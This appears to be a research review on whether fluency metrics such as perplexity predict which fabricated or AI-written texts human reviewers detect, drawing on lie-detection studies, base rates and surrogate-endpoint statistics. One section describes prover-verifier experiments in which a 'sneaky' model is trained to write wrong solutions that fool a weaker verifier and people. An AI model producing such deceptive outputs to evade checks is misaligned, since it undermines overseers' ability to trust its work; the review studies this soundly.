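|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the paper and check for fabrication | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% | 1.0 |
| Only check for fabrication | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57% | 1.1 |

The first method was more accurate, but d′ was almost the same for both, so the main difference is that o3 called papers fabricated more readily with the second method. The second d′ is only approximate because the hit rate was so close to 100%. The other two models did worse, and one flagged real papers more often than fabricated ones when it only had to check for fabrication.

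No people judged these papers, so *BadScientist* can't show whether human reviewers would have accepted them. The reviewing models are also much weaker than current ones, and they saw only the papers, without any code or data to check.

AI reviewers are probably a better proxy than perplexity for the criticisms that people make of a paper. Kim's study found that AI and human criticisms overlap, and there is no good reason to expect perplexity to identify a faulty method. None of these studies measured perplexity, though, so none compared the two on the same papers. There isn't enough evidence to recommend either as a proxy for whether reviewers catch deliberate fabrication.

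Even a good match might not last. Liu and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how authors and reviewers could adapt to each other. Let y be the share of reviews that rely on cheap signs of quality instead of careful checking. The advantage to an author of writing mainly to get accepted, rather than taking on riskier exploratory research, is

α + βy

If α is −1 and β is 3, for example, authors gain from writing for acceptance once more than a third of reviews are superficial. Reviewers also gain more from superficial checking as more authors write for acceptance and the workload grows. When both effects are strong enough, the community can settle into either of two stable states, one with careful reviews and exploratory research and the other with neither. The values are only illustrative, so the model doesn't predict outcomes at any real conference. But the model gives a reason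 to keep testing an AI reviewer against people after journals start using it, because authors will learn what it scores highly.

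## How rarity and trust change what reviewers catch

A journal referee who has never seen a fraudulent paper may read a page very differently from a volunteer who knows that half the papers in an experiment are fake, but the page's perplexity is the same for both. A score computed from the text might still rank texts correctly within one setting, but it can't be used to predict how much the catch rate for the same texts would change in another. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades in research on lie detection.

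### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 short messages from strangers, with no training or lie-detection equipment. On average, judges were right 54% of the time. They caught 47% of the lies and correctly accepted 61% of the truths, so their false-alarm rate was 39%. The average d′ was 0.24.

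Overall accuracy varied little between studies, but the share of lies that judges caught varied more. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to doubt more of the truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differ mostly in how readily judges called a message a lie, not in how well they could tell lies from truths.

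Most of the lies were spoken, so they are limited evidence about written deception. But some experiments also used transcripts, and people distinguished lies from truths about as well from a transcript as from a video with sound. They were more suspicious of the transcripts, though (d = 0.32, from five comparisons). If the words were the same in both versions, a fluency metric would have scored them the same.

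### Is trust a default?

Judges in these studies called about 57% of messages true, although usually only half were. Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, starts from this truth bias. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) explains that, under the theory, people normally accept a message without considering whether it might be a lie, unless something prompts them to. In an experiment, the researcher's question may be enough to prompt them.

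Levine's favourite example is psychology experiments in which research assistants pose as fellow participants. The real participants almost never suspect them, so their accuracy is "near zero, not 54%". If the theory is right, experiments that ask people whether a text is fake greatly overstate how often ordinary readers would notice one.

*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to misinformation and AI, and describes students who used references that don't exist. The theory could also explain why conference reviewers missed fabricated citations, since nothing prompted them to check.

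Fluency might matter more when deceptive text is rare and readers trust what they read than it does in experiments. An odd sentence could prompt a trusting reader to start checking, whereas a volunteer in an experiment is already checking. Perplexity could then predict which texts arouse suspicion in ordinary reading, even if it predicts volunteers' verdicts poorly. Testing this would require readers who didn't know the study was about deception.

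The psychologist Chris Street (2015) argues in *ALIED* that truth bias is an informed guess rather than a default. When people have good evidence about a particular statement, such as a known motive for lying, they use it. Otherwise, they rely on what they know about the setting. Most people are honest most of the time, so guessing "true" is usually right. In settings where people expect lies, the bias should reverse, and Street cites research in which police officers leaned towards disbelief.

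Street also objects that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended. If anything that leads people to judge a message a lie can later count as a trigger, the theory is hard to disprove.

Levine's account of the theory's origins, *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, gives a partial answer. Levine has never found a bias towards disbelief in his own data, even in an experiment that made participants highly suspicious. That counts against Street's prediction that the bias should readily reverse, though Street can point to other researchers' data. Levine's finding doesn't answer the objection about triggers, which researchers could meet only by naming the triggers in advance. Levine and Street have since compared their theories in a joint paper, *Lie–truth judgments* (2024).

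On either theory, a reader's suspicion depends partly on things outside the text. Dibia (2026) provides some evidence of this in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, which examined 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. Only 4.4% of these reviews suggested that AI had written the book. By contrast, when researchers asked the urologists in Hack's experiment directly, they attributed 38% of human-written abstracts to AI. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some readers may have suspected AI without mentioning it, and nobody knows which books AI wrote.

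Suspicion also varied with subject. It appeared in 35.1% of critical reviews of books about generative AI, 5.7% for gardening books and 1.0% for books on programming languages. Dibia proposes that when a book about AI disappoints readers, its subject makes them think of AI authorship. Some reviewers also noticed concrete signs unrelated to the subject, such as an author who didn't seem to exist.

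The generative AI books may also have contained more AI text, since many were self-published. The 35.1% is only 13 of 37 reviews, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

### Accuracy and the base rate

Nearly 90% of the groups in Bond and DePaulo's analysis judged equal numbers of lies and truths. In everyday life lies are much rarer, which changes the accuracy figure even if people's ability stays the same. In 2001, Hee Sun Park and Levine published a formula for this, which Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes in words:

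accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

With the averages from the meta-analysis, the results are:

half lies: 61% × 0.50 + 47% × 0.50 = 54%

5% lies: 61% × 0.95 + 47% × 0.05 = 60%

The judges are no better at recognising lies in the second case. They score higher because they judge truths more accurately than lies, and more of the messages are true. If they had called every message true, they would have scored 95% without catching any lies.

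Experiments support the formula. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues), three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants varied the share of lies in live conversations. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages, for people in the conversation and for those who only watched (average correlation 0.61).

Burgoon (2015), in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, objects that the formula describes accuracy without explaining it. Burgoon also argues that people's judgements do respond to how deceptive a message is, and that these experiments rest on a misunderstanding of interactive deception. Park and Levine (2015), in *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, reply with an analysis of Burgoon's data, which they say show that people are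 insensitive to whether others are telling the truth.

Burgoon is right about the first point. The formula is a weighted average, so it holds for any judge whose accuracy on lies and truths is known. But the claim that both accuracies stay the same when the base rate changes could be wrong. On the second point, an average d′ of 0.24 suggests that people are slightly sensitive to deception, at least from strangers and in short messages.

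### What a flag is worth

An editor usually wants to know how likely a flagged text is to be deceptive. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, then

share of flags that are right = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

If 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, the average judges from the meta-analysis would flag about 24 of the lies and 370 of the truths. A flag therefore raises the chance that a message is a lie from 5% to only 6%.

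Better reviewers have the same problem when fakes are rare enough. The reviewers in Gao's experiment on ChatGPT abstracts had a hit rate of 68% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. The table compares them with the lie-detection judges and Russell's five experts. For the experts, it uses the rates from their first batch of articles (92.7% hits and 4.0% false alarms). All the figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

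| Share of texts that are deceptive | Flags right: lie-detection judges | Flags right: Gao's reviewers | Flags right: Russell's experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 83% | 96% |
| 10% | 12% | 35% | 72% |
| 5% | 6% | 20% | 55% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 19% |

If 1% of texts were deceptive, about four in five of even the experts' flags would be wrong. At that base rate and with the same hit rate, Gao's reviewers would need a false-alarm rate below 0.7% for most of their flags to be right. Measuring a false-alarm rate that low reliably would take hundreds of honest texts, and Gao's experiment had 50.

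The base rate depends on the kind of deception. GPTZero found fabricated citations in about 1% of the accepted NeurIPS papers it checked, while Pangram labelled 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated. If Gao's reviewers did as well on the ICLR reviews as they did on abstracts, 56% of the reviews they flagged would be AI-generated.

A flag that is right 4.7% of the time can still be useful if flagged abstracts are easy to check. In 1,000 abstracts with ten fakes, Gao's reviewers would flag about 145, including seven of the fakes. Checking 145 abstracts against the trial registry takes much less work than checking all 1,000. But accusing authors based on a flag alone would be wrong about 95% of the time.

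### Why people miss rare targets

These calculations assume that reviewers behave the same way however rare the fakes are, but research on visual search suggests they may not. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images miss a target more often when it is rarely present. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that false alarms usually fall too. This suggests that people demand stronger evidence before reporting a rare target, and they also seem to give up sooner when they haven't found one.

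The effect also appears among professionals at work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe of people who read breast X-rays. They missed 30% of the cancers in a clinical setting, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when many of the images showed cancer. The images were the same, so no score computed from them could have predicted the difference. Other differences between the two settings may explain some of it.

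Suppose rarity affects text reviewers as much as it affected these readers, and only by making them more reluctant to raise a flag. In the model behind d′, a fall in the hit rate from 88% to 70% means that the threshold for raising a flag has risen by about 0.65 standard deviations. For Gao's reviewers, the same rise would have these effects (calculated here):

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
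|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 68% | 43% |
| False-alarm rate | 14% | 4% |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Flags right, if 1% of texts are fake | 4.7% | 9.4% |

Each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct, but the reviewers would miss more than half of the fakes. An experiment in which half of the texts are fake would overestimate how many fakes the same people catch at work, even if it measured their d′ correctly.

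Some of these misses may be easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that misses fall sharply if they can correct their answers. That suggests they often saw the target, or would have seen it, but answered too quickly. A journal referee has time to reread a paper and change a verdict, so rarity could have a smaller effect in peer review than in a timed search.

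Nobody appears to have tested the low-prevalence effect on AI-written text, and it might not carry over. A person searching an X-ray looks for one object in a particular place, while a reader who suspects AI often reacts to a whole passage. In an opposite effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, people widen their idea of what counts as a target as clear examples become rarer. An editor who sees few obvious fakes might start to suspect honest papers that are only formulaic. Cox studies whether feedback helps explain the difference between the two effects, and referees rarely get feedback on whether a paper they trusted was fabricated.

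### Warning people about deception

A warning could offset some of this complacency. In the text-conversation study by Kober and colleagues that Ramos cites, people who knew their partner might be a chatbot were 85% accurate, compared with 52%, about the level of guessing, for people who didn't know.

The difference is large, but the study had only 21 participants, all women. Ramos's method, which accounts only for the number of people, gives 95% intervals of roughly 65% to 95% for people who knew and 32% to 71% for people who didn't. These intervals were calculated for this report and assume that all 21 took part in both conditions.

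Earlier experiments on lies suggest a less useful effect. As Levine describes them, warnings make people less trusting, so they catch more lies but doubt more truths, and the gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a warning leads the judges in the meta-analysis to flag 10 percentage points more of both lies and truths, so that they catch 57% of lies and wrongly flag 49% of truths. Their accuracy stays at 54% when half of the messages are lies, but falls from 60% to 51% when 5% are.

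The two results could differ because people in a conversation can ask questions. Someone who suspects a chatbot can ask something a person would answer differently. Levine reports that well-chosen questions improve lie detection, but that just seeing someone questioned makes observers trust that person more without making them more accurate. Readers can't question an abstract, so a warning may help them less. Several groups of abstract reviewers did little better than guessing despite being warned.

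A warning might help more if it directed reviewers to evidence outside the text. According to Levine, people outside the laboratory mostly discover lies afterwards, through a confession or evidence that contradicts what someone said. For example, an editor who warns referees about invented citations also tells them what to look up.

### Learning and fatigue

The number of texts a reviewer has already judged may also matter. In Loth and colleagues' study of news items, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items, then declined after about 30, as participants increasingly answered "fake". Loth and colleagues attribute the decline to mental fatigue. If that is right, the same wording would arouse more suspicion late in a session than in the middle.

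The evidence for the decline is weak. The 1,054 participants averaged only about 2.2 judgements each, so at most 42 of them could have judged more than 30 items (calculated here). The paper states that every participant judged at least five items, which would require at least 5,270 judgements. It reports only 2,318, so at least one of the published figures is wrong. People who continued past 30 items may also have differed from those who stopped earlier.

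The decline is harder to interpret because nearly all the items were machine-written and participants didn't know this. They rated whether an item was fake separately from whether a machine wrote it, so a drift towards "fake" doesn't necessarily mean that they suspected AI more often. If they had, their accuracy about authorship should have risen.

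## What a valid measure of detectability would need

Researchers could run an experiment to settle whether perplexity predicts which deceptive texts reviewers catch. They would have to define what counts as catching a text, measure how often it happens with enough texts and reviewers, and compare the results with perplexity. Medical statisticians have worked on a similar problem for decades, because drug trials often measure something that changes quickly, such as blood pressure, in place of something that develops slowly, such as heart disease.

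### Defining the outcome

"Detectability" is too vague to measure unless it is defined for specific reviewers and conditions. One usable definition would be the share of cancer researchers who flag an altered abstract when they have three minutes to read it, know that one abstract in three contains a false change, and have a false-alarm rate of 10%.

Every part of that definition can affect the result. Experts and novices catch different texts, people looking for altered claims read differently from people looking for a chatbot's style, and reviewers may be less willing to flag a text when fakes are rare. A metric that passes the test under these conditions might still fail to predict what a referee catches when they have two weeks to review and no warning that the text could be fake.

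The false-alarm rate is hard to control because some reviewers are much more suspicious than others. One solution is to have reviewers rate their suspicion from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no. If each reviewer rates 30 honest texts, the researcher can count a text as flagged when the reviewer finds it more suspicious than at least 27 of them. This gives every reviewer the same false-alarm rate of 10%.

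The researcher should compare the metric with reviewers' hit rates on deceptive texts only, so that the result doesn't reflect how well the metric separates machine text from human text.

### The limit set by disagreement

As with the urologists' verdicts on abstracts, disagreement between reviewers limits how well any metric can do. The highest correlation it can be expected to reach is the square root of the reliability of their average verdict, meaning the expected correlation between that average and the average from another panel of the same size. For n raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives:

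reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the agreement between two individual raters. For the online profiles that Jakesch and colleagues studied, it was 0.07, measured as Fleiss' kappa, which is close to a correlation for yes-or-no verdicts.

| Raters per text | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

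With three raters per text, a researcher who found a correlation of 0.40 might dismiss a nearly perfect metric as weak. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about 120 raters per text. Raters may agree more on other tasks, and if their agreement were r = 0.3, ten raters would be enough for a reliability of 0.81. Researchers should therefore measure agreement in a pilot study before deciding how many raters to use.

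Dividing the observed correlation by the highest possible one corrects for this noise. With three raters, an observed 0.30 becomes 0.30 / 0.43, or about 0.70. But it also magnifies the uncertainty. With 100 texts, the 95% interval around 0.30 runs from 0.11 to 0.47. After correction, it runs from 0.26 to more than 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so the study would establish very little about the metric's quality.

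For a fixed number of judgements, more texts are better than more raters per text if the aim is only to detect a relationship. One judgement on each of 3,000 texts gives a better chance of detecting it than ten on each of 300. Several raters per text make sense when texts are expensive to prepare, or when the researcher wants to know how often people catch particular texts.

### How many methods to compare

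When researchers compare ways of producing text, such as rewriting tools or decoding strategies, each method is a single data point, no matter how many texts and raters contribute to its hit rate. A correlation has to reach 0.88 with five methods, 0.63 with ten and 0.50 with 16 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. Even with 16 methods, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.80.

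Sixteen methods is a minimum. If the true correlation is 0.5, about half of studies with 16 methods would fail to detect it. A study needs about 29 methods to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The methods should also be reasonably different from each other, since 16 settings of one program probably share the same weaknesses.

A correlation of 0.5 wouldn't be very useful anyway. If perplexity and hit rates both follow normal curves, the chance that the metric ranks two randomly chosen methods correctly is

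1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

with the arcsine in radians. That is 67% for a correlation of 0.5, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. It rises to 80% for a correlation of 0.8 and 86% for 0.9.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that replaces the outcome of interest. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition, which requires a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate to also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) set out four criteria for checking this. In the version below, methods of producing text take the place of treatments.

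| In a drug trial | For perplexity |
|---|---|
| The treatment affects the surrogate | Methods differ in the perplexity of their texts |
| The treatment affects the true outcome | Methods differ in how often reviewers catch their texts |
| The surrogate predicts the true outcome | A text's perplexity predicts whether reviewers catch it |
| Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome | Reviewers catch texts of equal perplexity equally often, whichever method produced them |

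The requirement about texts of equal perplexity is the most demanding. Suppose two rewriting tools both produce texts with a perplexity of 20, but reviewers catch 60% of one tool's texts and 30% of the other's. Something besides perplexity, perhaps tone, must explain the difference, and a researcher who relied on perplexity would wrongly conclude that the two tools' texts are equally easy to catch. Prentice describes the medical equivalent, in which a treatment affects mortality without acting through the surrogate measure.

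Prentice also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when the drugs being compared lower blood pressure, but probably not when they lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, a successful test on programs that swap single words wouldn't validate perplexity for chatbots that write whole essays.

Prentice's criteria are hard to apply, since a study with too few patients might find no remaining difference between treatments even if one exists. Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed estimating the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. But when Buyse and colleagues calculated this for two ovarian cancer trials, they got 134%, because the estimated effect changed direction after they adjusted for the surrogate.

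Buyse and colleagues instead combine data from many trials and measure the surrogate at two levels. The individual level concerns whether patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the true outcome. The trial level concerns whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome. For text, the trial-level relationship might be

change in suspicion = a + b × change in log-perplexity + error

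with one data point per method. The smaller the errors, the better perplexity predicts the effect of a new method on reviewers.

A study can measure one level well and reveal almost nothing about the other. Buyse and colleagues describe an eye-disease trial that used the change in vision after six months as a surrogate for the change after a year. For individual patients, the two changes had a correlation of 0.74 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.81). But the ratio of the treatment's effects on the two outcomes was 1.51 (95% interval −0.46 to 3.49), so even its sign was uncertain. Similarly, hundreds of texts from two rewriting tools could show precisely how perplexity relates to hit rates within each tool, yet be nearly useless for predicting how a third tool would compare.

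*Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* (Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues, 2002) argues for using many trials or treatment centres for this reason. The ovarian cancer data came from only four trials, which was too few, so Buyse and colleagues split the two larger trials by treatment centre to get 50 units to compare.

### A surrogate that failed

Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors had good reason to hope that suppressing them with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, which more than doubled the death rate even though they improved the surrogate measure, extra heartbeats.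 Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

A humanizer could fail similarly if it lowered perplexity by adding stock phrases. Its texts would score as more fluent, but experienced readers would be more suspicious of them.

Even a surrogate that meets Prentice's criteria may have no causal link to the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* attributes this partly to factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, a careless forger may leave both odd sentences and numbers that don't add up. Perplexity would then predict which papers reviewers catch, even if the reviewers noticed only the numbers. Polishing the sentences would lower the perplexity without making the papers harder to catch.

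### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies a broader set of checks from the social sciences to computer systems. A construct is something researchers can't observe directly, such as how effective a teacher is. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct, while reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree. Perplexity is very reliable, but it could still be an invalid measure of detectability.

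Several of the aspects of construct validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe are relevant here:

- **Content validity:** The measure should cover everything important about the construct. Perplexity covers unusual wording but leaves out whether the tone suits the occasion and whether the claims are true.
- **Discriminant validity:** The measure shouldn't respond to unrelated things. Perplexity falls as a text gets longer, whether or not reviewers become less suspicious.
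- **Convergent validity:** The measure should agree with other measures of the same construct, provided that researchers have already validated those.

Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the last condition with COMPAS, an American tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending and counts a new arrest as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests, but all of these tools could be wrong about crime in the same way. Similarly, agreement between perplexity and a chatbot's fluency ratings is weak evidence that either one predicts what reviewers catch.

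A proxy can also work differently for different groups. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health programmes that used patients' expected costs as a proxy for their need for care. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were much lower than those of white patients with similar needs, and the proxy understated their needs. Perplexity could have a similar flaw, since some honest essays by non-native writers have unusually low perplexity. A validation study should check the metric separately for these writers.

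AI researchers often skip such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and some of these only argued that their design suited the purpose. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A new metric should also add to what researchers already know. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) applies this standard to scores for how AI agents carry out tasks by testing what the scores add once the final status and cost are known. For tampering, the obvious baseline is the number of words changed. If this number predicts hit rates as well as perplexity does, there is no reason to calculate perplexity.

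### Optimising text against the metric

A validated metric can stop working once people use it as a target. How likely this is depends on how they use it.

Suppose perplexity and detectability have a correlation of 0.6 among texts from one tool. Someone generates 1,000 texts with that tool and keeps the one with the best perplexity. That text will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations better than average on perplexity and, if the relationship is linear, about 1.9 standard deviations better on detectability (0.6 × 3.2). The gain in detectability is smaller than the gain in perplexity, but the correlation from the validation study would have predicted it, because the text comes from the population that the study sampled.

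Training a model to produce low-perplexity text is riskier, because it can lead to kinds of text that weren't in the study. Training rewards all ways of lowering perplexity equally, including some, such as endless repetition, that make a text easier to catch. In Prentice's terms, the optimised text is a new treatment, so researchers have to test the metric on it again with people.

The same applies to models trained on human judgements, like the predictors of suspicion that Jakesch and colleagues built. These are the most direct alternative to perplexity because they are trained to predict the outcome itself. Jakesch and colleagues also did the necessary retest by showing new readers the texts that their models selected. But such a predictor may reflect patterns specific to one group of readers or one generation of chatbots, so the test should include readers and writing methods absent from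 the training data.

### Small models as stand-ins for hurried people

Another option is to replace a person who has little time with a small language model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely they were to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

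The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones, and then trained the prover against it.

In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made 15,983 judgements in total. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to judge. This suggests that making text easier for a small model to check can also make it easier for people to check.

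The evidence about deceptive solutions is weaker. People's accuracy in judging the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, as expected if what fooled the verifier also fooled people. But this result came from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

Another result from the pilot counts against using the verifier as a measure of detectability. In this version, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. The verifier generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly.

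The verifier's size mattered too. Training went badly when the verifier was a tenth the size of the main one and when it was as large as the prover, although poorly chosen settings may have contributed. A researcher would therefore need human results to choose a verifier that can stand in for human reviewers.

A verifier might also learn differences in style instead of learning to recognise errors, as Kirchner and colleagues warn. In the first round, a very small model could distinguish the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's almost perfectly, apparently from superficial features. This is another reason to test a proxy on deceptive texts alone.

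Kirchner and colleagues compared average human accuracy between rounds. To validate the verifier as a proxy, they would also have to show that its scores predict which wrong solutions people accept.

Later work has mostly concerned training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, address the method's loss of accuracy. Kirchner's prover solved about 60% of problems, against 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee have one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. Their system scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%), while their version of the earlier method scored 22.3%. But they ran no human experiments, so their results don't show whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likewise describes these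 games as mainly a way to train models.

### Regular human spot checks

Researchers don't have to choose between a metric and human reviewers. They can use the metric to predict the hit rate for every text, have people judge a random sample, and correct the predictions:

estimated hit rate = average prediction for all texts + average error in the sample

For example, a metric might predict that reviewers would catch 40% of 10,000 texts. For a random sample of 200 of those texts, it predicts 41%, but reviewers catch 53%. The predictions for the sample were 12 points too low, so the corrected estimate for all the texts is 52%. This correction works even when the metric is biased, because the bias can be estimated from the sample.

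*Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) notes that researchers in many fields collect surrogate measurements to make their statistics more efficient. If a fluency metric were the surrogate, the share of human checks it saved would depend on its correlation with the human verdicts. With the best weighting, and many more unchecked texts than checked ones, that share equals the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 saves 16% of the checks and 0.8 saves 64%. With three raters per text and agreement of 0.07 between them, even a perfect metric would save only about 18%.

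Researchers have to check a random sample of texts, because if they checked only the texts that the metric marks as suspicious, they would learn little about the others. They should also repeat the checks whenever the writing model, the reviewers or the task changes.

### A study that could justify using perplexity

The following study would test perplexity on tampering, where the case for fluency metrics is strongest.

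The researchers collect 300 recent abstracts from cancer trials and choose 30 methods of altering text, ranging from crude word-swapping programs to careful rewriting by current chatbots. Each method must make one important claim false in each of ten randomly assigned abstracts. A specialist who isn't one of the reviewers confirms that each altered claim is false.

**Reviewers.** Two hundred cancer researchers each rate how suspicious they find 45 abstracts, with three minutes per abstract and no access to other sources. Fifteen of the abstracts are altered and 30 are originals. The order is random, and no reviewer sees both versions of an abstract. Each altered abstract gets ten ratings and each original gets 20. The reviewing takes 450 hours in total.

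**Metric.** Before collecting ratings, the researchers publish their choice of scoring model and their prediction that the more the method raised an abstract's log-perplexity, the more often reviewers will catch it. They might choose the smallest version of GPT-2, since it matches human reading times better than much larger models do.

The researchers set each reviewer's threshold to give a 10% false-alarm rate and calculate the hit rates. They then correlate perplexity with hit rate, both across the 30 methods and among the texts within each method. They also check whether methods with similar perplexity have similar hit rates. Finally, they predict each method's hit rate from data on the other 29, and test whether using perplexity along with the number of words changed predicts it better than the number of words changed alone.

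Each method's hit rate would come from 100 judgements and have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, assuming reviewers agree as little as they did about online profiles. If the methods' true hit rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the highest possible correlation across methods is about 0.92. It would be much lower if the methods were all about equally hard to catch, so the study needs both crude and subtle methods.

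A correlation of 0.4 between perplexity and hit rate across the methods would be statistically significant, but perplexity would rank only 63% of pairs of methods correctly. A reasonable standard for using perplexity to compare methods would be a correlation of at least 0.85 in the predicted direction and a clear improvement over the word count. At 0.85, perplexity would rank about 82% of pairs correctly, or 75% at the lower end of the 95% interval (0.71 to 0.93 with 30 methods). Its predictions of a new method's hit rate would still typically be wrong by about nine points, so researchers could use it to rank methods but not to report exact hit rates.

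An editor who wants to screen individual manuscripts would need a strong correlation within methods too. With ten raters per text, noise limits the observed correlation to about 0.66, so 0.5 would be a good result, equivalent to about 0.76 after correcting for noise.

The researchers would then train several new methods to keep perplexity low and test the output on new reviewers. If the reviewers' hit rates fell as predicted, later studies of similar texts and reviewers could reasonably report perplexity instead of running a full human test, with occasional spot checks. If the hit rates didn't fall as predicted, perplexity would be suitable only for comparing methods that nobody had optimised to lower it.
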